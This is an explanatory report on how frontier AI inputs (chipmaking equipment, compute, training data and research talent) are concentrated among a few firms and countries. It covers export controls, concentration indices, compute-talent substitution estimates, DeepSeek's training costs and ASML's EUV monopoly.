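# Concentration of scarce frontier AI inputs: chipmaking equipment, computing power, training data and research talent

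## What frontier AI is made from and who supplies it

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, and usually among the most expensive to train. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading ones, but all three depend on other companies. Most of the chips come from designers such as Nvidia, a US company, which pays a Taiwanese company to manufacture them on Dutch, Japanese and American machines. The training data comes largely from the internet and is cleaned and sorted before use. Developers also need researchers who know how to turn chips and data into a model that performs well. Some of these inputs have many sellers, but others have only one or a handful, and governments have begun to use that dependence as leverage against each other.

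### Training and running a model

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means feeding the network examples and correcting the weights when its output is wrong, until errors become rare. The computing power this takes is called compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review initiated by a group of governments and written by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and adjust the balance of topics and languages. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not especially useful until post-training.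 In that stage, people write or grade sample answers, or software checks the model's solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. Post-training has so far used less compute than pre-training and far more human labour, though developers now generate part of the material with other models.

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the same review. An Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. One H100 would therefore need more than 3,000 years for such a run. At full speed, 100,000 of them would need about twelve days, but they never reach full speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

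A finished model still needs computing power because chips must run the network each time someone uses it, a process called inference. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves the answer but takes much more computation. A company that trained a good model and then lost its chips would therefore have little to sell.

Every stage depends on research skill, which is the hardest of the three inputs to see from outside. Researchers have to choose the network's design, decide which data to keep, pick the behaviour to reward and work out why a training run is going wrong, and companies publish little about this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a wrong choice can be expensive.

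### One chip, from design to data centre

These chips are AI accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell generation, is a useful example because its supply chain includes most of the important companies.

The process starts in California, where Nvidia's engineers design the chip. Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factories. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and the German-owned Siemens EDA as the three principal suppliers of this software. The British firm Arm licenses processor designs that other companies build into their own. American companies dominate design software, but this has not kept other countries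 out of chip design. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, points out that China, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries all design logic chips, and that software is easier to pass on than a physical machine.

The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Rubin's foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan are major wafer suppliers. The foundry lays a thin film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away the unwanted material, and repeats the process for the next layer. Production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

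Lithography, the printing of the pattern, determines how small the features can be. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The next most advanced method, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) lithography, sends 193-nanometre light through a film of water. ASML makes most of those machines too, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. A chip factory also needs equipment to deposit films, etch them and inspect the result, and no kind of machine can replace another. The leading suppliers of this other equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

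Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a process node and name it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number no longer measures any one part of the transistor. Newer nodes pack transistors more densely. TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometre-class node that fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The densest process that SMIC, China's leading foundry, runs in mass production fits about half as many.

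The foundry makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. For AI work, the die needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory dies stacked beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. All three supply it for Rubin, and The Investor (2026) reported industry estimates that put SK hynix well ahead.

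Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one accelerator. TSMC also does this step, using a process called CoWoS, which sets the dies side by side on a silicon base with copper wiring running through it. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power per chip have to combine several. Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. In a separate analysis of supply constraints, Epoch AI estimated that a logic die is manufactured about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before. It also estimated that packaging and HBM, more than logic, limited the output of AI chips in 2025.

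The last step is assembly. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its products. Server makers mount the accelerators in racks with ordinary processors, cooling and network equipment. Nvidia (2026) announced in May that more than 350 factories in 30 countries were helping to produce Rubin systems, and that 150 of its partners were in Taiwan. The racks are installed in data centres, many of which belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). High-speed networks in these data centres can link hundreds of thousands of accelerators to work as one computer.

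Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, called TPUs and Trainium. A developer that switches to them avoids Nvidia's prices but gains little security of supply, because these chips depend on most of the suppliers just described. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as users of the same three inputs: advanced wafers, most of which come from TSMC; packaging, which TSMC also essentially controls; and HBM from the same three memory makers.

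### Four inputs of different kinds

Four inputs in this account look scarce enough to bargain over: expertise in chipmaking equipment, high-performance computing, curated data, and talent for designing and training models. The consequences of owning one of these inputs depend largely on what kind of thing it is.

A company that buys a chipmaking machine gets the expertise built into it, but the seller keeps most of the knowledge of how to make one. The buyer's factory then depends on the supplier's engineers and spare parts for years. According to the policy journal American Affairs, American toolmakers had to pull their US staff out of Chinese factories when the United States restricted chipmaking technology in October 2022. This left fewer people to maintain the machines already installed there.

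The stock of high-performance computing capacity grows as new chips arrive and loses value quickly as better ones replace them. Capacity that one developer is using is unavailable to others. Owners can rent out capacity by the hour, which lets companies and countries use chips they could not buy, but the owner can end the rental.

Copying curated data costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, and a copy is very hard to take back. A finished model's outputs can also be used to train another model, a technique known as distillation. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so by itself it helps followers catch up but does not advance the frontier.

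Employers cannot own researchers. A researcher who resigns takes along skills that no document fully records. Unlike a dataset, a researcher cannot work at two companies at once and has a say in where to go. A government or company that wants to keep researchers has to persuade them to stay or restrict their movement.

Data centres also need electricity. Its supply and transmission are the main limits on building data centres outside China, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Chips and power equipment require refined minerals such as gallium, graphite and rare earths. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that China dominates the production or processing of each.

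### The parties and the rules

No state controls every step of the frontier AI supply chain. The table, which draws mainly on Marciniak, shows what each of the main states supplies and what it has to get from others.

| State | What it supplies | Main companies | What it needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing, frontier models | Nvidia, AMD, Synopsys, Cadence, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, the hyperscalers, OpenAI, Anthropic | Fabrication, packaging and most HBM from Asia; lithography machines from the Netherlands |
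| Taiwan | Advanced fabrication, packaging, servers | TSMC, Hon Hai, Wistron | Equipment, software, materials, energy and customers |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | ASML | Specialised optical, laser, mechanical and electronic parts |
| South Korea | HBM, some advanced fabrication | SK hynix, Samsung | Machinery and chemicals |
| Japan | Wafers, chemicals, chipmaking equipment | Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, Nikon | Foreign chipmakers to buy them |
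| China | Refined minerals, older-generation chips, electronics assembly, AI models | Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Advanced lithography machines, HBM, leading accelerators |

China has tried harder than any other country to fill its supply gaps alone. Huawei is its leading designer of AI chips and CXMT its leading memory maker. On paper, the best Chinese accelerators are still closer to what Nvidia sold about five years ago than to what it sells now, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). Nvidia's software is also more mature.

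The companies' interests do not always match those of the states where they are based. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell to China. The hyperscalers are Nvidia's customers, and several are also its competitors. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely on cloud companies for compute, while Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and develops AI. Trade statistics also obscure where equipment ends up, because it passes through Taiwan on its way to other countries. Nvidia estimated that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

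States intervene in this trade mainly through export controls, which are laws that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The government can refuse a licence, delay it or attach conditions. From August 2022, for example, Nvidia needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. It offered weaker models, and the United States extended the requirement to several of those in October 2023 and to another, the H20, in April 2025. The policy loosened on 13 January 2026, when the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licences for the more powerful H200 and began to judge applications case by case, with security checks and independent testing as conditions, as Geopolitical Monitor reported. Few sales followed. The Chinese government had been discouraging purchases from Nvidia, and in August deliveries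 of the H200 to China remained highly uncertain, according to TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026).

The foreign direct product rule extends such a law beyond the US border. Without it the law would be weak, since so many of the factories are in Asia. The rule lets the United States claim control over an item that a foreign company makes abroad if US technology, software or equipment went into making it. In May 2020 the United States applied the rule to Huawei, cutting it off from US technology worldwide, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with most of its factories in Taiwan, uses American tools, so it needed Washington's permission to keep making the chips that Huawei had designed. The rule reaches this far only because advanced factories everywhere depend on American equipment and software, and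 it would not cover a factory that had replaced all of it.

The US government also asks allies to adopt their own export controls. It imposed its October 2022 equipment restrictions without agreement from the Netherlands or Japan, whose companies sold machines that the Chinese factories needed. Both countries have since restricted exports of EUV machines and some immersion DUV machines.

The United States can stop a Taiwanese foundry from serving a Chinese customer, but American developers cannot get their chips without that foundry and the Dutch machines inside it. China lacks both, but it refines the minerals that all of them use. How much power over others does each of these inputs give its holder?

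## When a concentrated input is also a bottleneck

An input gives its holder power when buyers have few suppliers to choose from and cannot work without it. Market shares indicate fairly well how many suppliers there are, but they are poor evidence of how much buyers need the input, because a company can hold the whole market for something its customers could give up next year.

### Measuring concentration

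Concentration is how far the supply of an input lies with few firms or few countries. Competition authorities measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up squared market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the market shares of the n suppliers, as fractions. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

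In advanced packaging, for example, TSMC has about 90% of the market, so it alone contributes about 8,100 points (90²) to the index. The remaining 10% would add 100 points if one rival held it, or 10 points if ten rivals split it equally. Small suppliers therefore hardly affect the index, while a small error in the leader's share changes it a lot. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from an AI policy institute, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market between 80% and 95%, so Nvidia could contribute anywhere from 6,400 to about 9,000 points.

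Akimitsu scored the whole supply chain on this scale, using figures available in July 2026. The last column of the table shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
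| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration rises with distance from the finished product. Most of the public argument about monopoly in AI concerns model developers and cloud companies, which have the lowest concentration scores. Regulators also have more influence over these companies, for example by blocking a merger between two cloud companies, than over the supply of EUV machines, where they cannot create a second manufacturer.

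### Firms, countries and other things to count

Measured concentration depends heavily on whether the unit is the developer or the country. Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to some 20 developers with equal shares. By country, the index was about 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released by July, so 2025, the last full year, is a safer guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that year's sample and American ones released 68, which gives an index of a little over 4,000. A business choosing a model has many sellers, but a government that had lost access to both American and Chinese models would have very few.

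The sample also includes 164 "frontier" models in one year, far more than the handful of leading systems. An index for those systems alone would almost certainly be higher than 490.

The usage figure has a different weakness. It comes from a single day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a platform that passes software developers' requests on to many companies' models. Developers who use such a platform are the customers most inclined to shop around. The data exclude people who open ChatGPT directly and, for example, a bank with its own contract with Anthropic, so the true figure for all use could be well above 1,150. Among the other scores, only the one for EUV is beyond dispute, because the cloud score measures revenue rather than installed chips and the memory and packaging scores rely on market-research firms' estimates.

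Another approach is to count relationships between organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map links such as supply contracts, investments and partnerships among about 9,700 organisations. Unlike market shares, such a map can show who depends on whom. However, the search started from 36 model providers, so coverage is best around them, and public documents leave out private deals. A plain count of links would also rank a company with a hundred minor partnerships above a machine maker whose five customers have no other supplier.

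Economists have a more basic objection to inferring market power from market shares. Carl Shapiro, whose work Akimitsu reviews, points out that a company may have a large share because it is more efficient than its rivals. A large share also gives little power over prices if newcomers can enter easily or the buyer is strong. Even whether concentration is rising or falling can depend on how the market is defined. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that US market concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

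Akimitsu replies that each market in the table is a single production step that users cannot bypass. This is convincing for EUV and packaging, but the argument then depends on there being no other production route, which the index cannot establish.

### Price and quantity

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits output however much there is of the others. It can be a very cheap input. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the quantity of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is θ = px/C. Each extra dollar on the price adds x dollars to the cost, so for small changes:

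percentage rise in C ÷ percentage rise in p = px/C = θ

The result still holds if the manufacturer responds by changing the recipe, because a manufacturer already using the cheapest recipe gains almost nothing from a small adjustment.

Suppose a product costs $1,000 to make, and one input accounts for $1 of that, or 0.1%. If the input's price rises tenfold, the product's unit cost rises by $9, or 0.9%, and by less if the manufacturer finds a way to use less of the input. But if the input becomes unavailable, the manufacturer can't make the product and loses all the profit on it.

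Akimitsu estimates that gallium accounts for almost none of a finished chip's cost. Raising the price of such an input would therefore do little harm, but a government that controls the supply can do a great deal by stopping shipments.

High-bandwidth memory is different because it makes up much more of an accelerator's cost. Its price rose more than sixfold in about six months, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* (May 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and some Chinese cloud companies raised their API prices by as much as 463% as computing costs grew. If an input makes up a fifth of unit cost, a sixfold increase in its price doubles that cost. Memory makers can therefore hurt their customers by raising prices as well as by withholding supply.

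### How easily one input replaces another

A shortage can stop production or only hamper it, depending on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, σ is 2.

Economists often build σ into a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For output F and two inputs K and L, it is:

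F = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a is the weight on K. Suppose the two weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Then suppose K falls by half.

At σ = 0, output equals the smaller input, as with left and right shoes, so halving one input leaves 50% of output. At σ = 1, output is √(K × L) and falls to √0.5, or 71%. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output falls to (0.5 × 0.707 + 0.5 × 1)², or 73%.

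The last two results are nearly the same because losing half of one input is a fairly mild shortage, but they differ more when the cuts are deeper. The table shows how much output remains if L stays at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Half of K left | 1% of K left | No K left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 71% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 73% | 30% | 25% |

An elasticity below 1 also caps output. At σ = 0.5, with K fixed at 1, output cannot exceed 2 no matter how much L the producer adds. At σ = 1 or above there is no cap, so a producer with enough L can make up for the shortage of K.

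Real-world elasticities are hard to measure, and the estimates come from changes much smaller than an embargo. Akimitsu reports a US Department of Energy estimate that doubling the price of heavy rare earths would cut their content in certain magnets by about 43%. For an input that is a small part of cost, this implies a σ of roughly 0.8. But engineers who can make a magnet with 43% less of an element may not know how to make one without it. Users also often take longer to switch materials altogether than one would expect from prices. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, but users have not made the switch that the industry had long expected at a ratio of three to one.

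### Compute and research skill

Of the four inputs, compute and research skill are the only pair for which someone has tried to measure how far one can substitute for the other. Good researchers might choose their experiments so well that they need far fewer of them, or every promising idea might eventually need a test on a large number of chips, no matter how skilled the researcher.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They were studying whether AI systems that do AI research could speed it up explosively without more chips, and considered this plausible only if σ is above 1. σ also matters for a country with excellent researchers but too few chips.

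Their method assumes that a company buys research as cheaply as it can, and so shifts towards whichever input gets cheaper. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. When they measured compute in arithmetic operations, σ was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy substitutes.

They then measured a company's research compute instead by the number of frontier-size training runs it could support, because an experiment on a small, old model may reveal little about a much larger one. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

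Both estimates use the same 27 observations, but they differ because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, so by that measure companies appear to have shifted their spending towards the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. But models grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on the input that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they have no good way to replace it.

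The frontier-experiments estimate has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the estimated number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close statistical fit is little evidence that the estimate is right.

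The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used. It falls to 0.89 when chip prices are calculated another way, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar.

Better figures for research compute have since appeared. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Research therefore cost several times as much as the final runs, rather than a third as much.

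An error of this size matters because the ratio seems to change from year to year. If the error were constant, it would be absorbed into the equation's constant term. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A single σ for "compute" may also be too crude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for experiments, for running AI research assistants and for training the finished model as separate inputs, and a developer could run short of any of them. The low estimate seems to fit a frontier company better, since most of its research budget goes on experiments and other exploratory work, but the number itself deserves little weight.

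### What DeepSeek's cheap training showed

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to test directly whether access to the best chips is a bottleneck. US export controls had kept it from buying Nvidia's best chips, so it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100 in peak speed but have slower connections between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, eleven times as many, for comparable or worse performance.

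Much of the saving came from the design of the network, which is called a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, the fragment of text that a model processes at one time. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its weights for each token, which is also about eleven times as many as V3 uses. DeepSeek's engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and use less memory. They also arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was still travelling between them.

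Research skill therefore replaced a great deal of the compute needed to reach a given model quality. Meta's result suggests that replacing research skill with compute is harder, since Meta had the chips but got less out of them.

But DeepSeek's V3 took about as much computing power to train as a model of its size normally would. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and estimated about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. The $5.6 million also excludes earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek said at the time. If the final run took the same share of the research budget as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total would have been between $25 million and $58 million. IAPS notes that V3 matched the performance of GPT-4, a 2023 model, for about a tenth of the training cost, and credits newer Nvidia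 chips as well as better algorithms.

John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that Chinese companies had learned to use chips very efficiently because chips were scarce, and that they would be formidable once China could make its own. IAPS accepts that the controls pushed companies towards efficiency but denies that having fewer chips is an advantage. If it were, companies would be selling their chips, and universities, which have few, would be leading the field. Developers who learn to get more from each chip tend to train bigger models and serve more users. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

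Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, also conclude that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's reduce the need for compute at the margin but leave the advantages of scale in place. They cite Abbott and Marar for the contrary view that talent and well-chosen data can offset an incumbent's resources.

DeepSeek's record since then mostly supports IAPS. Its chief executive had already said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. A year after V3, the company wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the new model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and promised to increase that compute.

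DeepSeek's next major model did use more computing power. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, up from 14.8 trillion for V3. Pre-training V4 took about 10^25 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. That is three times as many as V3 took, but less than a tenth of the largest runs of 2025.

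DeepSeek judged V4 to be three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested it in April and put the overall lag at about eight months. The gap varied a lot between tests. V4 scored 97% in a mathematics competition where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished programming test it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. V4 cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

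Skill did less to help DeepSeek serve customers. The company acknowledged at launch that a shortage of high-end compute left it with very limited capacity for the larger version of V4, Gizchina reported. The company expected the constraint to last until Huawei shipped its new Ascend systems in volume in the second half of 2026, according to the South China Morning Post.

DeepSeek was also following others, which is cheaper than leading. A company behind the frontier can read about what worked, train on other models' outputs and skip many failed experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is limited. Still, V3's low cost better indicates the cost of matching existing capabilities than the cost of surpassing them.

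### Concentrated but replaceable, and the reverse

Cobalt refining has a country-level concentration score of 6,241 in Akimitsu's data, far above that of high-bandwidth memory, because China does 79% of it. Yet many battery buyers can avoid cobalt by choosing lithium iron phosphate batteries, whose share of the electric-vehicle market grew from about 10% in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. Recycled scrap also covers a quarter of US cobalt consumption.

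Silicon metal has a concentration score of 7,590, with 87% of production in China. Chipmakers have no substitute for silicon, but they could get it from other countries. Quartz, the raw material, is one of the most common minerals on Earth, and any country with cheap electricity can smelt it. Western smelters closed because power became too expensive, not because they lacked quartz or expertise.

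Gallium, at 9,804, is harder to classify. China makes about 99% of the primary supply and has already restricted exports. But the metal is not rare. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it. Akimitsu cites one assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current production. Gallium will remain a bottleneck until enough refineries install the equipment to recover it.

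By contrast, no company or foreign state dominates the US electricity supply, so Akimitsu gives electricity no index, but it can still be a bottleneck. A developer cannot train models on its accelerators without a power connection. A typical new generator waits about five years to connect to the US grid, compared with less than two in 2008, and projects with about 2,600 gigawatts of capacity are waiting in the queue. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. No rival can exploit the connection delay by threatening to withhold electricity, because the delay comes from permits, transmission lines and construction.

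EUV lithography is both concentrated and a bottleneck. Chipmakers cannot print the finest patterns without ASML's machines, however much memory, electricity or model-design talent is available. Such an input is a chokepoint if others cannot soon replace it, which for EUV depends on how long a rival would need to build its own machine.

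## Why chipmaking equipment is hard to copy

Chipmakers use EUV because light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print, its critical dimension (CD), follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the lenses or mirrors gather and focus the light. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. With k₁ at 0.3, an immersion DUV machine (193 nanometres, NA 1.35) prints features as small as about 43 nanometres, a standard EUV machine (13.5 nanometres, NA 0.33) about 12, and ASML's newest type, High NA (NA 0.55), about 7. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, improvements in these three terms have made its machines' resolution about a hundred times finer in 40 years.

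The short wavelength also makes the rest of the machine much harder to build.

### From tin droplet to printed wafer

No ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough EUV light, so the machine makes it from tin. A nozzle releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet. The second heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, turning it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, builds the source around lasers from Trumpf of Germany. According to Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, only these two companies together can build it. The laser has to hit the tiny moving droplets every time, because each miss reduces the light and slows the factory down. Tin from the exploding droplets also settles on the mirror that collects the light.

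Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. The German optics company Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors. It coats each one with a stack of layers a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and Zeiss sets the thickness so that the reflections reinforce one another. Even so, a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, and after ten such mirrors only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, is left. If each mirror reflected 65%, only 1.3% would be left, so a slight flaw in the coating process could halve the machine's speed.

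The light then bounces off a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and the mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The machine prints one small area, moves the wafer and prints the next. A chip has many layers, and each has to line up precisely with the one below. Engineers call the misalignment between layers overlay error, and ASML's best immersion DUV machines keep it within 1.5 nanometres. ASML's current standard EUV machine prints 220 wafers an hour, or about one every 16 seconds, so it has to move the wafer very fast and still position it almost perfectly.

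ASML itself mainly makes all this work as one machine. It designs the moving stages and the control software, and it sells separate instruments that measure printed wafers and feed corrections into the next exposure. Lithography is the only production step in which a factory can make such corrections chip by chip.

### How ASML came to be alone

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the Dutch companies Philips and ASM International. The Dutch economics ministry helped set it up, and subsidies paid for about half of its early research. Such help is not unusual in the industry. *Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain* (Graham, Dani and Gregoriou, 2026) mapped the supply links among 122 companies, identified eight bottleneck firms and found that governments had helped some of them stay ahead.

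Much of the early EUV research was American, and the US Department of Energy paid for it. When Congress cut the funding in 1996, Intel formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss started a European programme in 1998, and the two efforts merged a year later. Intel supported the merger because it wanted more potential suppliers for the eventual machines. The leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, was already a member. Nikon and Canon were the other obvious candidates, but tensions between the United States and Japan kept them out.

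ASML received a licence to make EUV machines. In 2001 it completed its purchase of Silicon Valley Group, which also had a licence. Intel had wanted a wider choice of suppliers, but ASML was now the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

In Dylan's account, the licence played a large part in ASML's monopoly. It gave ASML a head start, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Silicon Valley Group had a licence too and became a takeover target. Patents also last only about 20 years, so most of those from the 1990s have expired, yet no second supplier has appeared.

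AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by a group best known for forecasting AI development, puts more weight on what happened after the licence. ASML had demonstration machines by 2006, but commercial production with EUV did not start until 2019. Its engineers tried xenon as the fuel for the light source before settling on tin. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, its future customers for the machines, bought stakes in ASML to keep the work going. On this account, ASML needed those 13 years to make the machines process wafers reliably enough for both it and its customers to make money, and Nikon and Canon failed at that step.

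The second explanation fits the long delay better, though being shut out of the American research must have made the Japanese companies' task harder. Any newcomer would also have to match ASML's spending. Its research budget for all its products grew from €2.0 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025, and totaled €23 billion over those seven years.

ASML's contracts now forbid its most important suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. ASML also owns 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics and works only for ASML. Even a well-funded rival therefore could not simply order the same parts.

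### Knowledge that documents do not convey

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice rather than from documents. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who introduced the idea, used the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a description. Technicians who work on EUV machines have to learn from experience how to replace the wiring around the nozzle that releases the tin.

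Tacit knowledge differs from trade secrets and patents, which can be written down. A company keeps a trade secret to itself, but a thief who copies the file has it. ASML acknowledges that outsiders and employees have stolen some of its intellectual property. A patent is public, and only the law stops a reader from using it. Tacit knowledge is also narrower than skilled labour. A company can recruit good optical or software engineers from many industries, but ASML reports that people with the expertise its machines require are scarce and usually can't be found in other industries. It trains its own, and the training takes longer as the machines become more complex.

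ASML has even lost some of this knowledge about its own products. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which it introduced in the early 1990s, are still in use, but the engineers who understood them are retiring. To keep the machines running until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer parts of equipment it designed. Some of the electronics are also obsolete, and suppliers have stopped supporting them.

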